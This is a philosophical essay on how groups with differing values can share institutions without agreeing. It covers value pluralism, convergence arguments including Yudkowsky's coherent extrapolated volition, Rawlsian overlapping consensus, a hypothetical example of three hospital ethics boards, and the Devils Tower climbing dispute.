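# Polycentric value coherence: how groups with different values can fit together without agreeing

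## What does it mean for values to fit together without being agreed?

A society, institution or machine has polycentric value coherence when its parts act on different values and still fit together, without a single agreement about values that covers them all. Most countries are something like this. Their citizens belong to churches, professions, families and towns with different priorities, and these differences often persist however much people discuss them, yet the hospitals stay open and most people pay their debts. What follows is about how this is possible, when it breaks down, and whether anyone can bring it about on purpose.

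"Polycentric value coherence" is not a standard term. The nearest established one is "polycentric moral order", which the political philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018) used in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* for a society in which everybody shares some fundamental rules while other rules hold only within smaller networks. For instance, everyone in a town might hold everyone else to a rule against assault, while only the members of one congregation hold each other to a rule about the sabbath. Gaus also modelled how people could arrive at such rules without anyone planning them (discussed in a later section). His term is about rules, while polycentric value coherence also covers whether the values behind the rules fit into one order.

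### Stances and centres

A *value stance* is what a person or group considers right or important on some range of questions, including how they rank the options. For example, a kidney charity has a stance on organ donation but probably none on fishing quotas.

A stance also includes more than values. Gaus breaks what he calls a moral perspective into six elements: a set of evaluative standards, a method for reaching and revising those standards, a way of sorting the world into categories, a set of options for each decision, models that predict each option's results, and a function that turns all of this into a ranking. People can differ on any of the six. In Gaus's example, many opponents of abortion rights place the embryo in the category of beings with a soul, while many defenders have no such category. He argues that the dispute would therefore remain intractable even if both sides held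 the same evaluative standards.

He calculates that if each element allowed ten reasonable positions, and every combination were also reasonable, there would be a million reasonable perspectives. Complete agreement on evaluative standards would still leave 100,000. The numbers are only an illustration, and they depend heavily on the assumption about combinations, though how someone sorts the world surely limits what they can predict about it. But even if the number were much smaller, agreeing on a list of values would not be enough to give people the same ranking.

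*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values that can conflict and do not all reduce to one. It is a claim about values, not about people. Monists think there is one ultimate value, such as happiness, and that friendship and knowledge matter only so far as they contribute to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out, almost everyone accepts that many different things are valuable, so the disagreement is about the most basic level. One argument for pluralism is that someone who has chosen rightly can still reasonably regret the option they gave up, which would be strange if the chosen option just offered more of the same value.

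Most of what follows does not depend on whether pluralism or monism is true. If pluralism is true, groups may differ because more than one thing is worth caring about. If monism is true, at least some of the groups that differ about what matters most are mistaken, but they still have to share institutions such as hospitals.

A *centre* is a body with authority to decide some questions for some people, such as a parish council or a medical licensing board. An arrangement is *polycentric* when it has many centres that decide partly on their own but under some common rules. The usual starting point is a 1961 article by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren on the government of metropolitan areas. A decade later, Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* restated the article's definition as many centres of decision making that are formally independent of each other.

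Independence alone would only give a crowd of offices. The page *Polycentrism*, on a Tufts University site, quotes the rest of the 1961 wording, in which the centres "take each other into account". They compete, make contracts, cooperate, or turn to some central mechanism when they conflict, and they form a system to the extent that they behave towards each other in consistent and predictable ways. Nothing in this requires the centres to want the same things. (The history of the idea comes later, with the question of who should decide what.)

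### Three kinds of coherence

Two people agree on a question when they give the same answer. Coherence is looser, and the word covers several things that don't always occur together.

A school and a swimming club both put a child's health above attendance, so a child with a fever stays home from both. The school also has views about homework and the club has views about diving, but neither has a view on the other's subject. A group of stances has *pairwise fit* when every two of them agree on the questions they both address, as the school's and the club's do here. Pairwise fit can be very easy to achieve, because two stances that address no common question have it automatically.

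*Joint fit* is more demanding. It requires one overall ranking that contains every local ranking. Suppose two friends are planning a trip. One cares more about low cost than about comfort, and the other cares more about comfort than about a short journey. Ranking low cost first, comfort second and a short journey third preserves both views. Neither friend holds this overall ranking, and joint fit doesn't require either of them to adopt it.

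If stances all fit into one ranking, no two of them contradict each other. But with three or more stances, every pair can be compatible even when no single ranking fits them all. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2025, preprint) makes this point about sources that each rank only some of the items, such as conference reviewers who each read some of the submissions. These sources can agree wherever their rankings overlap and still have no common ranking.

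Two neighbours in a block of flats might disagree about evenings, with one thinking music matters more and the other thinking sleep does. These views contradict each other, so they lack even pairwise fit. But both neighbours accept the house rule that music stops at ten, and both take their complaints to the same residents' committee. They have *practical coherence*, which means the parties can act together and settle disputes by accepted rules, whether or not their stances have joint fit. Gaus gives a real example from his own neighbourhood, which had about as many hybrid cars as pickup trucks but still had an active neighbourhood organisation.

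Practical coherence still requires some agreement. The neighbours agree on the ten o'clock rule and on who hears complaints, but they don't agree on the values at stake and may not even agree that the rule is a good one. Gaus describes this kind of situation, in which people accept the same rules of justice while disagreeing about whether those rules are just. A later section discusses the hard question of how much people must agree on.

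Joint fit also doesn't guarantee practical coherence. Two villages could have values that fit together perfectly but no accepted way of deciding who pays for a bridge.

### Three hospital boards

The following hypothetical example recurs throughout this report. A hospital network has three ethics boards that decide who gets a scarce bed or treatment. Their decisions depend on three considerations: how badly off a patient is (need), how much the treatment would help (expected benefit), and how long the patient has waited. Each board settles one kind of conflict.

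| Board | The conflict it settles | What it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | Need against expected benefit | Need |
| Board 2 | Expected benefit against waiting time | Expected benefit |
| Board 3 | Waiting time against need | Waiting time |

If two patients have waited equally long, and one is sicker while the other would gain more from the bed, the case goes to board 1, which gives the bed to the sicker patient. The other boards work the same way.

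The boards have pairwise fit. Boards 1 and 2 both deal with expected benefit, but board 1 compares it with need and board 2 compares it with waiting time, so they make no comparison in common and cannot contradict each other. The same is true of the other pairs. But the three boards do not have joint fit, because no single ranking of the three considerations contains all three rulings, as a later section proves. Sargsyan works through the same pattern using the letters A, B and C in place of the hospital's considerations.

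They have practical coherence as long as every case raises only two of the considerations, the network has a rule for sending each case to the right board, and the staff accept the verdicts. A network like this could run for years without anybody noticing anything odd.

Problems arise when one case raises all three considerations. Suppose three patients need the same bed. P is the sickest, Q would benefit most and R has waited longest, and they are otherwise alike. Each board has a ruling that applies to part of the case, but none has authority over the whole. Board 1's ruling favours P over Q, board 2's favours Q over R, and board 3's favours R over P. Whoever gets the bed, one board's ruling favours another patient over them, even though nobody has changed their mind or misapplied a rule.

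The network could restore practical coherence by setting up a fourth board for such cases or holding a lottery, provided the staff accepted the new procedure. This would not restore joint fit, because any choice among P, Q and R would override one of the three rulings.

The three-patient case would be exactly as hard if all three boards also ranked a patient's ability to pay below everything else. Each pair of boards would then share a comparison and agree on it. Boards 1 and 2, for instance, would both rank expected benefit above ability to pay. So the difficulty doesn't depend on the boards agreeing only in the trivial sense that no two of them compare the same things.

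### Relativism, tolerance and averaging

*Pluralism*, an encyclopedia entry (Yumatle, 2015), distinguishes pluralism from relativism, the view that each group is right by its own standards and that nobody can judge between groups from outside. Both positions use the word "incommensurable", which means having no common measure, but relativists apply it to whole cultures. On their view, moral judgments from different cultures do not translate into each other, so strictly speaking the two sides do not disagree. Pluralists apply the word to values, which conflict within cultures as well as between them. A pluralist can still rank conflicting values, at least provisionally, and give reasons for the ranking, but something of worth is lost whichever way the decision goes.

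The boards fit the pluralist description well enough. The members of board 1 see the appeal of both need and benefit. They can argue for their ruling, and they could be wrong about it. Isaiah Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, rejected the confusion of pluralism with relativism. "I am not a relativist", he wrote, and he denied that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like preferring coffee with milk.

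Yumatle's contrast uses a strong form of relativism, and some relativists would accept a weaker one. Nothing here refutes relativism, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats value pluralism as independent of any particular theory about the status of moral claims, and relativists can live under house rules like anyone else. But they cannot use "right by its own lights" to settle a shared case. When P, Q and R are waiting for the bed, every board is right by its own lights, so that standard cannot determine who gets it.

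Tolerance is a closer match, but it mostly means leaving people alone. Two sects that never meet can tolerate each other. The boards can also tolerate each other by not interfering with one another's rulings, but a nurse still wouldn't know whom to admit. Practical coherence requires more than tolerance because the parties have to follow common rules, sometimes including rules they would not have chosen. It also allows for less tolerance in some cases, since the common rules may forbid things that a very tolerant person would accept, as the ten o'clock rule does.

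When groups with different values meet in the middle, the compromise can contradict all of them. Suppose the network asks each board to give 2 points to its first consideration and 1 point to the other one it deals with. Board 1 gives need 2 and expected benefit 1, board 2 gives expected benefit 2 and waiting time 1, and board 3 gives waiting time 2 and need 1. Every consideration averages 1.5, so the compromise counts all three equally, although each board puts one of its considerations ahead of the other.

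Averaging also changes who decides. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a preprint on economic planning by computer, describes a model in which the planner takes in local information as an averaged correction, but the regional units make no decisions, hold no budgets and cannot appeal against central targets. The preprint therefore classes the planner as centralized. That seems right, because a board that only sends in its numbers is supplying data for somebody else's decision and is no longer a centre.

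*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, 2026), also a preprint, takes a position in between. It starts from the observation that members of a society may share a set of values but interpret and weigh them differently. Participants each state their value system and how far they are willing to concede, and the method then produces several agreements, where earlier methods look for a single one. This loses less than a single average would. But it is still a way of combining values, and people under different agreements would need another way to settle a case that involves them both.

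## Would people's values converge if they reasoned well enough?

The methods for combining values at the end of the last section take people's differences as given. But people may differ about values only because they know too little, think too hastily or favour their own side. If so, the conflict among the three hospital boards is temporary, and polycentric coherence is a stopgap. No single ranking contains all three of their rulings, so if a correct ranking exists, at least one board has made a mistake, and better reasoning might expose it.

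### From moral truth to agreement

Moral realists, as Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, defines them, hold that people who make moral judgments are trying to report facts, and that some of these reports are true. This doesn't yet imply that anyone will agree. There could be a fact about who should get the bed that nobody ever finds out. To get from truth to agreement, a realist has to add a premise about how people would discover the truth:

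1. Moral claims can be true or false.
2. If they are true, they are true for everyone, and not only relative to a person or culture.
3. Under ideal conditions, with enough information and careful enough thought, everyone would come to believe the true ones.
4. So under ideal conditions everyone would agree.

*An Alternative to Relativism* calls the combination of the first three claims "convergentism" and treats it as the common-sense picture of moral belief. It also lists questions on which thoughtful people may never completely agree, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals that die instantly and painlessly.

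Realists offer explanations for current disagreement. Two societies might both hold that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances but differ over infanticide because only one faces famine. Other disputes may come from factual errors or self-interest.

The third premise is the weak one. If "ideal conditions" means whatever conditions lead people to the truth, everyone converges by definition and the premise is trivial. A useful version has to describe good reasoning without specifying which conclusions it should reach.

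### Michael Smith's argument and what became of it

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out what the philosopher Michael Smith meant by a fully rational agent in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. Such an agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. She is also free of depression, apathy and similar states, and she wants her desires to be coherent and justified. These conditions don't specify what she will end up wanting.

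Thirty years later, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, went back over the argument. In outline it runs as follows:

1. People have a reason to bring something about only if it is desirable, which means that a fully rational person would want it for its own sake.
2. A desire that someone merely happens to have is arbitrary, and arbitrary desires don't give reasons.
3. So there are reasons only if all fully rational agents would want the same things.
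4. Moral argument tends to bring people into agreement, and the best explanation is that they are closing in on moral truths that reason alone can discover.
5. So fully rational agents probably would want the same things, and there are reasons for action.

Here, "all" means every possible reasoner. If every actual human wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would still be an accident, because there could have been people who all wanted something else.

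Smith treats tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so rational people can have different tastes as long as they agree about what to want in each set of circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that a wine drinker has a reason to visit a bar with good wine, and that he would have the same reason if he shared the taste. Sobel thinks this may well work for tastes, but he points out that people also have ideals, which they want to live by even if their preferences change. He takes the distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Some ideals are personal, and a man can be committed to dressing fashionably without thinking that anyone else has to be. Full convergence therefore requires agreement on much more than morality.

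Sobel also denies that reasons depend on convergence. If they did, someone who discovered that other rational agents had different desires would have no reason to avoid pain, which is very hard to believe.

He also criticizes the fourth premise, which *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls the Historical Thesis. People have often come to agree because one side had power, or because they already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Such agreement is no evidence of what reasoning can do. To support the premise, Smith would need a series of cases in which radically different cultures converged because of good arguments and facts. Smith also agreed with Derek Parfit that belief in God had held back moral reasoning. Since a great deal of past moral agreement rested on religious authority, Smith's own view implies that this agreement is little evidence of how informed people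 would reason without religion.

Smith now thinks the 1994 argument fails, though for a different reason. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each adjusts principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, a method known as reflective equilibrium, and each examines the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who wants rules that people could justify to each other. Smith can't pick out the ideal reasoner as the one whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that there are facts about what is desirable. In 1994 he had tried to exclude people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now says he couldn't define either without presupposing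 the right answers.

He still defends universal moral requirements, but now argues for them from the nature of agency. He starts from the idea that agents can be better or worse as agents, much as parasites can be better or worse at living off a host. So the failure of the 1994 argument shows how hard it is to argue that ideal reasoners would agree without assuming that conclusion, but it doesn't show that they would disagree.

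### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a very powerful AI should do for humankind, and his answer requires less agreement than Smith's. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take A, but in a sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense Fred's volition. To extrapolate it, the AI would predict what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wishes he were, and had developed further in the company of other people.

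The proposal then looks for coherence among these predicted wishes, by which Yudkowsky means strong agreement between many of them without strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak and self-contradictory preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and consistent preference held by 10%. Steering the world towards one particular future would also take more agreement than preventing something. Where people's wishes diverge unpredictably, the AI should leave options open, and if the whole prediction becomes too chaotic, it should stop.

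Yudkowsky's case can also be put as an argument:

1. What people would want after learning and reflecting is a better guide to helping them than what they ask for now.
2. On at least some important matters, these reflective wishes would strongly agree.
3. So a powerful AI that is meant to help humankind should act on those matters and leave the rest open.

Extrapolated volition doesn't assume that everyone's values would converge. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory of what to care about. If members of the public reflected and still disagreed about whether need should come before waiting time, extrapolated volition might not settle the hospital's case.

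But the protection for people who disagree is weaker than it looks. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky worries that the rules about coherence could make the system too hard to improve, and he says the first version might not include them. He also accepts that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group, that group might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He suggests that the programmers could then refuse to go ahead, or a "Last Judge" could look at the predicted outcome and veto it. He declines to write in a bill of rights because he doesn't trust himself to choose the rights.

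### When reasoning leaves the choice open

Value pluralists think ideal reasoners may have nothing to converge on. Berlin thought liberty and equality conflict by their nature, so no amount of reflection would remove the conflict. Two people could fully understand both values and still choose differently between them.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) makes the idea more precise by calling two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. To test for this, suppose a woman can become a nurse or a violinist, and neither career seems better for her. If the two careers were exactly equal, raising the nurse's pay by £100 a year would make nursing better. But it's quite natural for her to think that nursing still isn't better after the raise, in which case the careers weren't equal to begin with.

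Raz concluded that such options cannot be compared. Ruth Chang disagrees. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she argues that two things can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad painter, whom she calls Talentlessi. She imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, that runs from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. One small improvement surely can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Yet neither is more creative than the other, and a slight improvement in one of them wouldn't change that, so they aren't equal either and must be on a par.

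One objection is that reasoning by small steps often goes wrong when concepts are vague. The philosopher John Broome has argued that in many apparent cases of incommensurability, it is actually indeterminate which option is better. On either account, a reasoner who knows everything relevant could still lack a reason that settles the choice.

Because of parity, people's beliefs about value could also converge without their choices converging. Ideal reasoners might agree completely about how good the two careers are, including that they are on a par, yet one might become a nurse and another a violinist. Similarly, if need and waiting time were on a par in some cases, two hospitals could adopt different rules without either making a mistake.

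### The burdens of judgment

John Rawls gave a different explanation of lasting disagreement, and it doesn't depend on pluralism. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed what he called the burdens of judgment, the reasons why sincere and reasonable people reach different conclusions even when none of them is prejudiced or selfish. There are six, given here with hospital examples:

1. The evidence is complex and points in different directions. Doctors may honestly disagree about how much a treatment would help Q.
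2. People can agree on which considerations matter and still give them different weights.
3. Concepts are vague and have hard cases. "Sickest" might mean closest to death or in the most pain.
4. Experience shapes how people read evidence and weigh values, and experience varies a great deal in a modern society. Someone who has spent years on an intensive care ward may see the case differently from someone who answers calls from the waiting list.
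5. There are often different kinds of consideration on both sides of a question, which makes an overall assessment difficult.
6. Institutions have room for only some of the values people care about. A hospital that keeps beds empty for emergencies will have a longer waiting list.

Some of these burdens would get lighter as people became more like ideal reasoners. More information would help with the first, and clearer definitions would help with the third. It's less obvious that reflection would remove the second, fifth and sixth, unless there is a correct set of weights to discover. The fourth might remain, depending on how much of a person's history an ideal reasoner keeps.

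Rawls didn't need to settle this. His claim was about people living under free institutions, where he expected reasonable disagreement to last. The burdens therefore show why a country shouldn't wait for agreement, but they don't show that agreement would be impossible for perfect reasoners. (What Rawls thought such people could still share is a matter for the next section.)

### The "Axiom of Rational Convergence"

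Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* that much thinking about AI safety assumes convergence without saying so. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, rational agents would all arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They cite Yudkowsky's essay as an example.

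They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom. Geometers can keep that axiom and describe a flat plane, or replace it and describe a curved surface, and each choice gives a consistent geometry. Similarly, they suggest, one can build a theory of AI safety that takes disagreement as basic and asks how people can live together. (A later section covers the design principles they derive from this.)

The analogy shows at most that rejecting the axiom is consistent. To show that it's also sensible, Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information or time to think. They also argue that people can't reliably tell which of their moral rules other cultures could accept, because a society may punish breaches of an important rule and a silly one in the same way.

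They say that even what we call facts depend on culturally contingent norms of evidence, which is a stronger claim than their practical conclusion requires. For that conclusion, it is enough to separate disputes that better information might resolve from disputes between incompatible value systems, as they still do.

Some readers replied online that the criticism is mistaken, because extrapolated volition acts only where human values already cohere and doesn't impose coherence elsewhere. This seems basically right as a reading of Yudkowsky, given his doubts about a unifying theory, so the axiom describes his view poorly. But the worry about who measures coherence is still a good one, because somebody would have to build the procedure and decide what counts as knowing more or being a better person. If the builders can't tell their own culture's rules from universal ones, they may find coherence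 where outsiders would see the builders' values.

### What the data show

The best-known evidence of moral agreement across cultures comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. They searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting prior possession. They then recorded whether the society regarded the behaviour as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed dominance.

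This is strong evidence that very different societies approve of similar kinds of behaviour, but little evidence of how they rank them. Two societies can both approve of helping kin and of dividing resources fairly, but disagree about whether an official should give his nephew a job. Sobel makes a related distinction between thick and thin convergence, and the convergence Curry and his colleagues found is fairly thin. In Sobel's example, two people who both want to hear music agree about less than two people who both want to hear the same Rolling Stones album very loud.

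Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, however, found in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) that national values moved further apart on average between 1981 and 2022. They used data on 406,185 people in 76 countries from the World Values Survey, which repeatedly asks about matters such as religion, child-rearing and sexual morality. The divergence was sharpest on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from much of the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike. These results don't contradict the ethnographic findings, since people who all approve of helping their group can still disagree about divorce.

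Neither study surveyed ideal reasoners, so it's not obvious how much we can learn about them from either. Countries might diverge because their citizens have different information or live under different conditions, and some of that divergence could disappear if everyone were well informed. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because people can come to share a value through trade, conquest or television without anybody having reasoned well. According to the abstract of a talk, Canal-U's *The Persistence of Moral Disagreement*, several cross-cultural studies suggest disagreement would survive even among rational, impartial and fully informed people. That conclusion requires ruling out the other explanations. A more direct test would be to give people who disagree the same facts and plenty of time to argue, then see whether the gap narrows, though even that would show only the first few steps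 towards ideal reasoning.

Surveys do bear on Smith's fourth premise, because it was a claim about actual history. Four decades of growing differences over tolerance make it harder to say that people generally tend towards agreement. Smith could answer that his claim was about what happens when people argue, which surveys don't measure. But then, as Sobel said, he would need a history of such arguments to support it.

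### Who can accept polycentric coherence?

Even if ideal reasoners would agree, that might not help people who have to decide now, such as hospital staff who must assign a bed this afternoon. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* casts doubt on whether reflective equilibrium produces convergence, and adds that convergence only under idealized conditions wouldn't give actual people the access to moral facts that defenders of convergence wanted.

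So a realist can accept polycentric coherence as a policy under uncertainty. She may believe that one of the three boards is wrong without knowing which, and giving one board control of everything would risk spreading its mistake to every case. Realism also leaves room for open questions because, as Enoch points out in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, it claims that some moral truths are objective, not that all of them are. A realist who is very confident about some question will be less willing to leave it to local boards, and I think that's reasonable. Few people, for example, would want local boards to decide whether to allow slavery.

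Pluralists can accept moral disagreement as permanent, at least where they think values conflict and reason doesn't settle the ranking. Many pluralists are also realists, who think the conflicting values are all real. Non-cognitivists, who deny that moral judgments report facts, can accept permanent disagreement too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if moral convictions are desires, a moral disagreement can be a conflict between desires that can't all be satisfied, and people need institutions to handle such conflicts whatever the truth about morality.

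Smith's 1994 view fits worst with polycentric value coherence. He could have treated polycentric institutions as temporary, but his theory implied that if rational people would never converge, nobody had a reason to do anything, including follow the hospital's rules.

A realist running the hospital would keep comparing the boards' results, hoping to eventually replace the three rules with one. A pluralist might expect the three rules to last and spend more time on a fair procedure for cases like that of P, Q and R.

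## How much must everyone share?

A fair procedure for P, Q and R helps the hospital only if all three boards accept it. So even groups that have given up on agreeing about values need something in common. Their *shared core* is whatever every party accepts, possibly for different reasons. Political philosophers disagree about how big this core has to be. John Rawls thought citizens need to share a conception of justice, while Ryan Muldoon thinks people can manage by bargaining, even if they don't describe the world in the same terms. Any ordering of the positions in between, from most common ground to least, is rough because some concern principles and others concern verdicts or procedures.

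A dispute over Devils Tower, a column of rock about 265 metres high on federal land in Wyoming, illustrates the differences. Climbers prize its long vertical cracks. The Lakota and other Plains peoples hold it sacred, and many of their ceremonies there take place in June. In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, a symposium on Muldoon's book of the same name, Scott describes a Lakota believer who cares far more about having the site undisturbed during a ritual than about being free to preach in public. American law on religious freedom generally protects preaching better than it protects a ritual site from disturbance.

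In 1995, after talks with climbing organisations, tribal groups and others, the National Park Service asked climbers to voluntarily stay off the Tower every June. It also planned to stop licensing commercial guides for that month, but guides sued and a federal judge blocked the plan in 1996. The Service then dropped it. June climbing fell by about 80% at first, though some climbers have always ignored the request.

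### A shared conception of justice

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, started from the lasting disagreement he expected under free institutions, which he called the fact of pluralism. He argued that a state could keep everyone committed to a single religious or moral doctrine only by oppression. He thought this was as true of the liberal philosophies of Kant and Mill as of Catholicism, because many citizens don't share Kant's ideal of autonomy or Mill's ideal of individuality. He therefore looked for a *political conception of justice*, which has three features:

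- It applies to society's main political, social and economic institutions, and leaves the rest of life alone.
- It doesn't depend on any comprehensive doctrine, meaning a religion or philosophy that covers what is valuable in life generally.
- It draws on ideas already present in a democracy's public culture, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal.

An *overlapping consensus* exists when people with opposing doctrines endorse the same political conception of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. A Catholic might support religious liberty because she believes faith must be freely given, and an atheist because he thinks governments are bad judges of religion. They can still disagree about God, marriage and the point of life. Rawls expected the arrangement to last because both support it on moral grounds and so would not replace it if they got the chance.

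Some readers worried that this made political philosophy "political" in the wrong way, as though Rawls had designed a compromise to suit whichever groups were strong. Rawls (1989) replied in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* that philosophers first work out the conception of justice from shared ideas, and only then ask whether the doctrines people actually hold could support it.

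Rawls (1997) later loosened the shared core in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, allowing a family of liberal conceptions of justice. They all list certain basic rights, give those rights special priority and ensure that everyone has the means to use them. Citizens may disagree about which conception is best, but on fundamental questions they should support their positions with reasons they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. Rawls's example is Michael Servetus, who could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake but couldn't have been expected to accept the reasons.

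Both sides at Devils Tower can meet this standard. The Lakota can appeal to religious liberty, and the climbers can appeal to equal access to public land. But meeting the standard doesn't settle how the Park Service should weigh the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* calls public reason "inconclusive" when it seems to support several answers but gives no way to choose between them. Rawls would say that if officials and citizens all followed public reason, their decision is binding even on those who think it mistaken. He would also let the Lakota say in a political debate that the rock is sacred, if they gave a reason in political terms in due course. Critics think this is unfair to religious people, who have to translate what matters most to them into political terms, while secular citizens often don't.

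The best-known objection is that overlapping consensus counts only "reasonable" people, which makes agreement much easier to find because it leaves out those most likely to object. For Rawls, reasonable citizens are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them, and they accept that the burdens of judgment lead sincere people to different conclusions. He wrote that political liberalism "does not engage" those who want to enforce the whole truth through politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as a dilemma. If theorists idealize people only slightly, a racist's objection might count against a law banning discrimination. If they idealize them heavily, hardly any real person belongs to the group whose acceptance matters, and it's unclear why real people should care what that group would accept.

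Rawls's defenders reply that every theory has to discount some people's views, since nobody thinks a law against murder needs the consent of murderers. They add that "unreasonable" is a technical term, and that the people it describes need not lose any rights. This is a fair answer to the charge of mistreatment, but it helps less with stability, because unreasonable citizens still vote and some may riot.

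*Pluralism, Deliberation and Multiple Democracies* (Bianchin, 2015) discusses the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara's proposal for societies with many such citizens. Some people would support the constitution as liberals, others for reasons within their own doctrines, and the rest out of prudence. Bianchin asks why liberal principles should be the ones everyone else has to adapt to. It's a good question, but Ferrara's mixture probably describes real democracies better than a complete overlapping consensus does.

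### The same rule for different reasons

If people can endorse a conception of justice for different reasons, perhaps they can also endorse individual laws for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* sets out the principle that a coercive law L is publicly justified in a group P exactly when every member i of P has a sufficient reason Rᵢ to endorse L. Both sides of the debate can use this principle, but they disagree about whether everyone must share the reasons R₁, R₂ and so on.

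On *consensus* views, people must share reasons for accepting a rule, at least in the sense that everyone recognizes those reasons as relevant. Albert may support a law because it promotes equality of opportunity and Betty because it protects religious freedom, as long as each accepts the other's reason as relevant. On *convergence* views, their reasons can have nothing in common. If one person has apples and wants bananas, and another has bananas and wants apples, both have a reason to trade, and neither needs to understand the other's taste in fruit. *Convergence* here means accepting the same rule, not coming to hold the same values.

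Convergence theorists still exclude some reasons. They commonly require at least that a reason be intelligible, meaning that others can see why it counts as a reason by its holder's standards. A climber who thinks the Tower is only rock can see why a Lakota, given her beliefs, wants nobody on it during a ceremony. He might keep away in June out of courtesy, or because he fears a compulsory ban. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends such justifications and suggests that accepting them might make political liberalism more attractive to religious critics.

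Such a rule should last because everybody has their own reason to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes another argument, about trust, to Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich. Making a case in another group's terms takes effort, so it may be better evidence of a willingness to cooperate than repeating phrases everyone knows.

Consensus theorists worry that people will offer each other arguments they don't believe. The more serious problem, called the empty set objection, is that if everyone's private reasons count, everyone seems to have a veto, and few laws will survive. Gaus replies that people should compare each proposed rule with having no rule at all. Most of us would rather live under a rule we think second best than have none.

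How well this works depends on what happens without a rule. Suppose a climber would most like unrestricted climbing, then a voluntary closure, then a ban, and a Lakota elder ranks these the other way round. If having no rule means years of lawsuits and confrontations at the foot of the rock, both might prefer the voluntary closure. But if it means people can climb whenever they like, the climber already has his first choice and can veto everything else. Gaus's reply is strongest when the lack of a rule hurts everyone, as it would on a road where nobody knew which side to drive on.

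Many of these theorists also presume in favour of liberty, so anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it. This presumption seems to favour the climbers at Devils Tower. But the elder could answer that people hammering and shouting above a ceremony are interfering with her liberty. The two sides would then have to agree on who is restricting whom before they could apply the presumption.

### Agreement on verdicts

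The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed that people often agree about what to do in a particular case even when they can't agree on a general theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that much of law works this way. One judge on a panel may care most about welfare and another about rights. They can still agree that a certain dismissal was unlawful and give a modest reason, such as its similarity to an earlier case, without addressing their deeper disagreement.

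Sunstein thought this helps people live together because those who lose a decision aren't told that their religion or philosophy is false, and they may win next time. The litigation over Devils Tower ended with an even narrower ruling. In 1999 a federal appeals court left the voluntary closure in place because the climbers who were suing hadn't shown that it injured them, so the judges didn't have to decide whether the government had favoured a religion.

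Ronald Dworkin objected that judges can't avoid theory so easily. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so a judge who relies on similarity needs a view about which similarities matter. Decisions made one at a time may also conflict, as the hospital boards' rulings do over P, Q and R.

Sunstein answered that judges are busy and have limited authority, and that ambitious theories also lead to bad decisions. He accepted that courts sometimes need to go deeper. His answer seems right for disputes that arrive one by one and don't interact much, but less so for decisions that compete for the same resource, as when a nurse has three patients and one bed.

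### A fair hearing

Stuart Hampshire expected even less agreement about outcomes. In *Justice Is Conflict* (2000) he argued that conflict between ideals is permanent, both in societies and within a single mind, but that people can still share the practice of hearing both sides before deciding, as courts, parliaments and strike negotiations do. He thought the source of this practice doesn't depend on culture, because anyone facing a hard decision already weighs the considerations for and against it in their own head, much as real opponents argue the two sides in a public hearing.

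The talks before the 1995 plan fit this description fairly well. Climbers and tribal representatives could both make their case without agreeing on what the Tower is. A group that loses after a proper hearing has more reason to put up with the result than one that nobody consulted.

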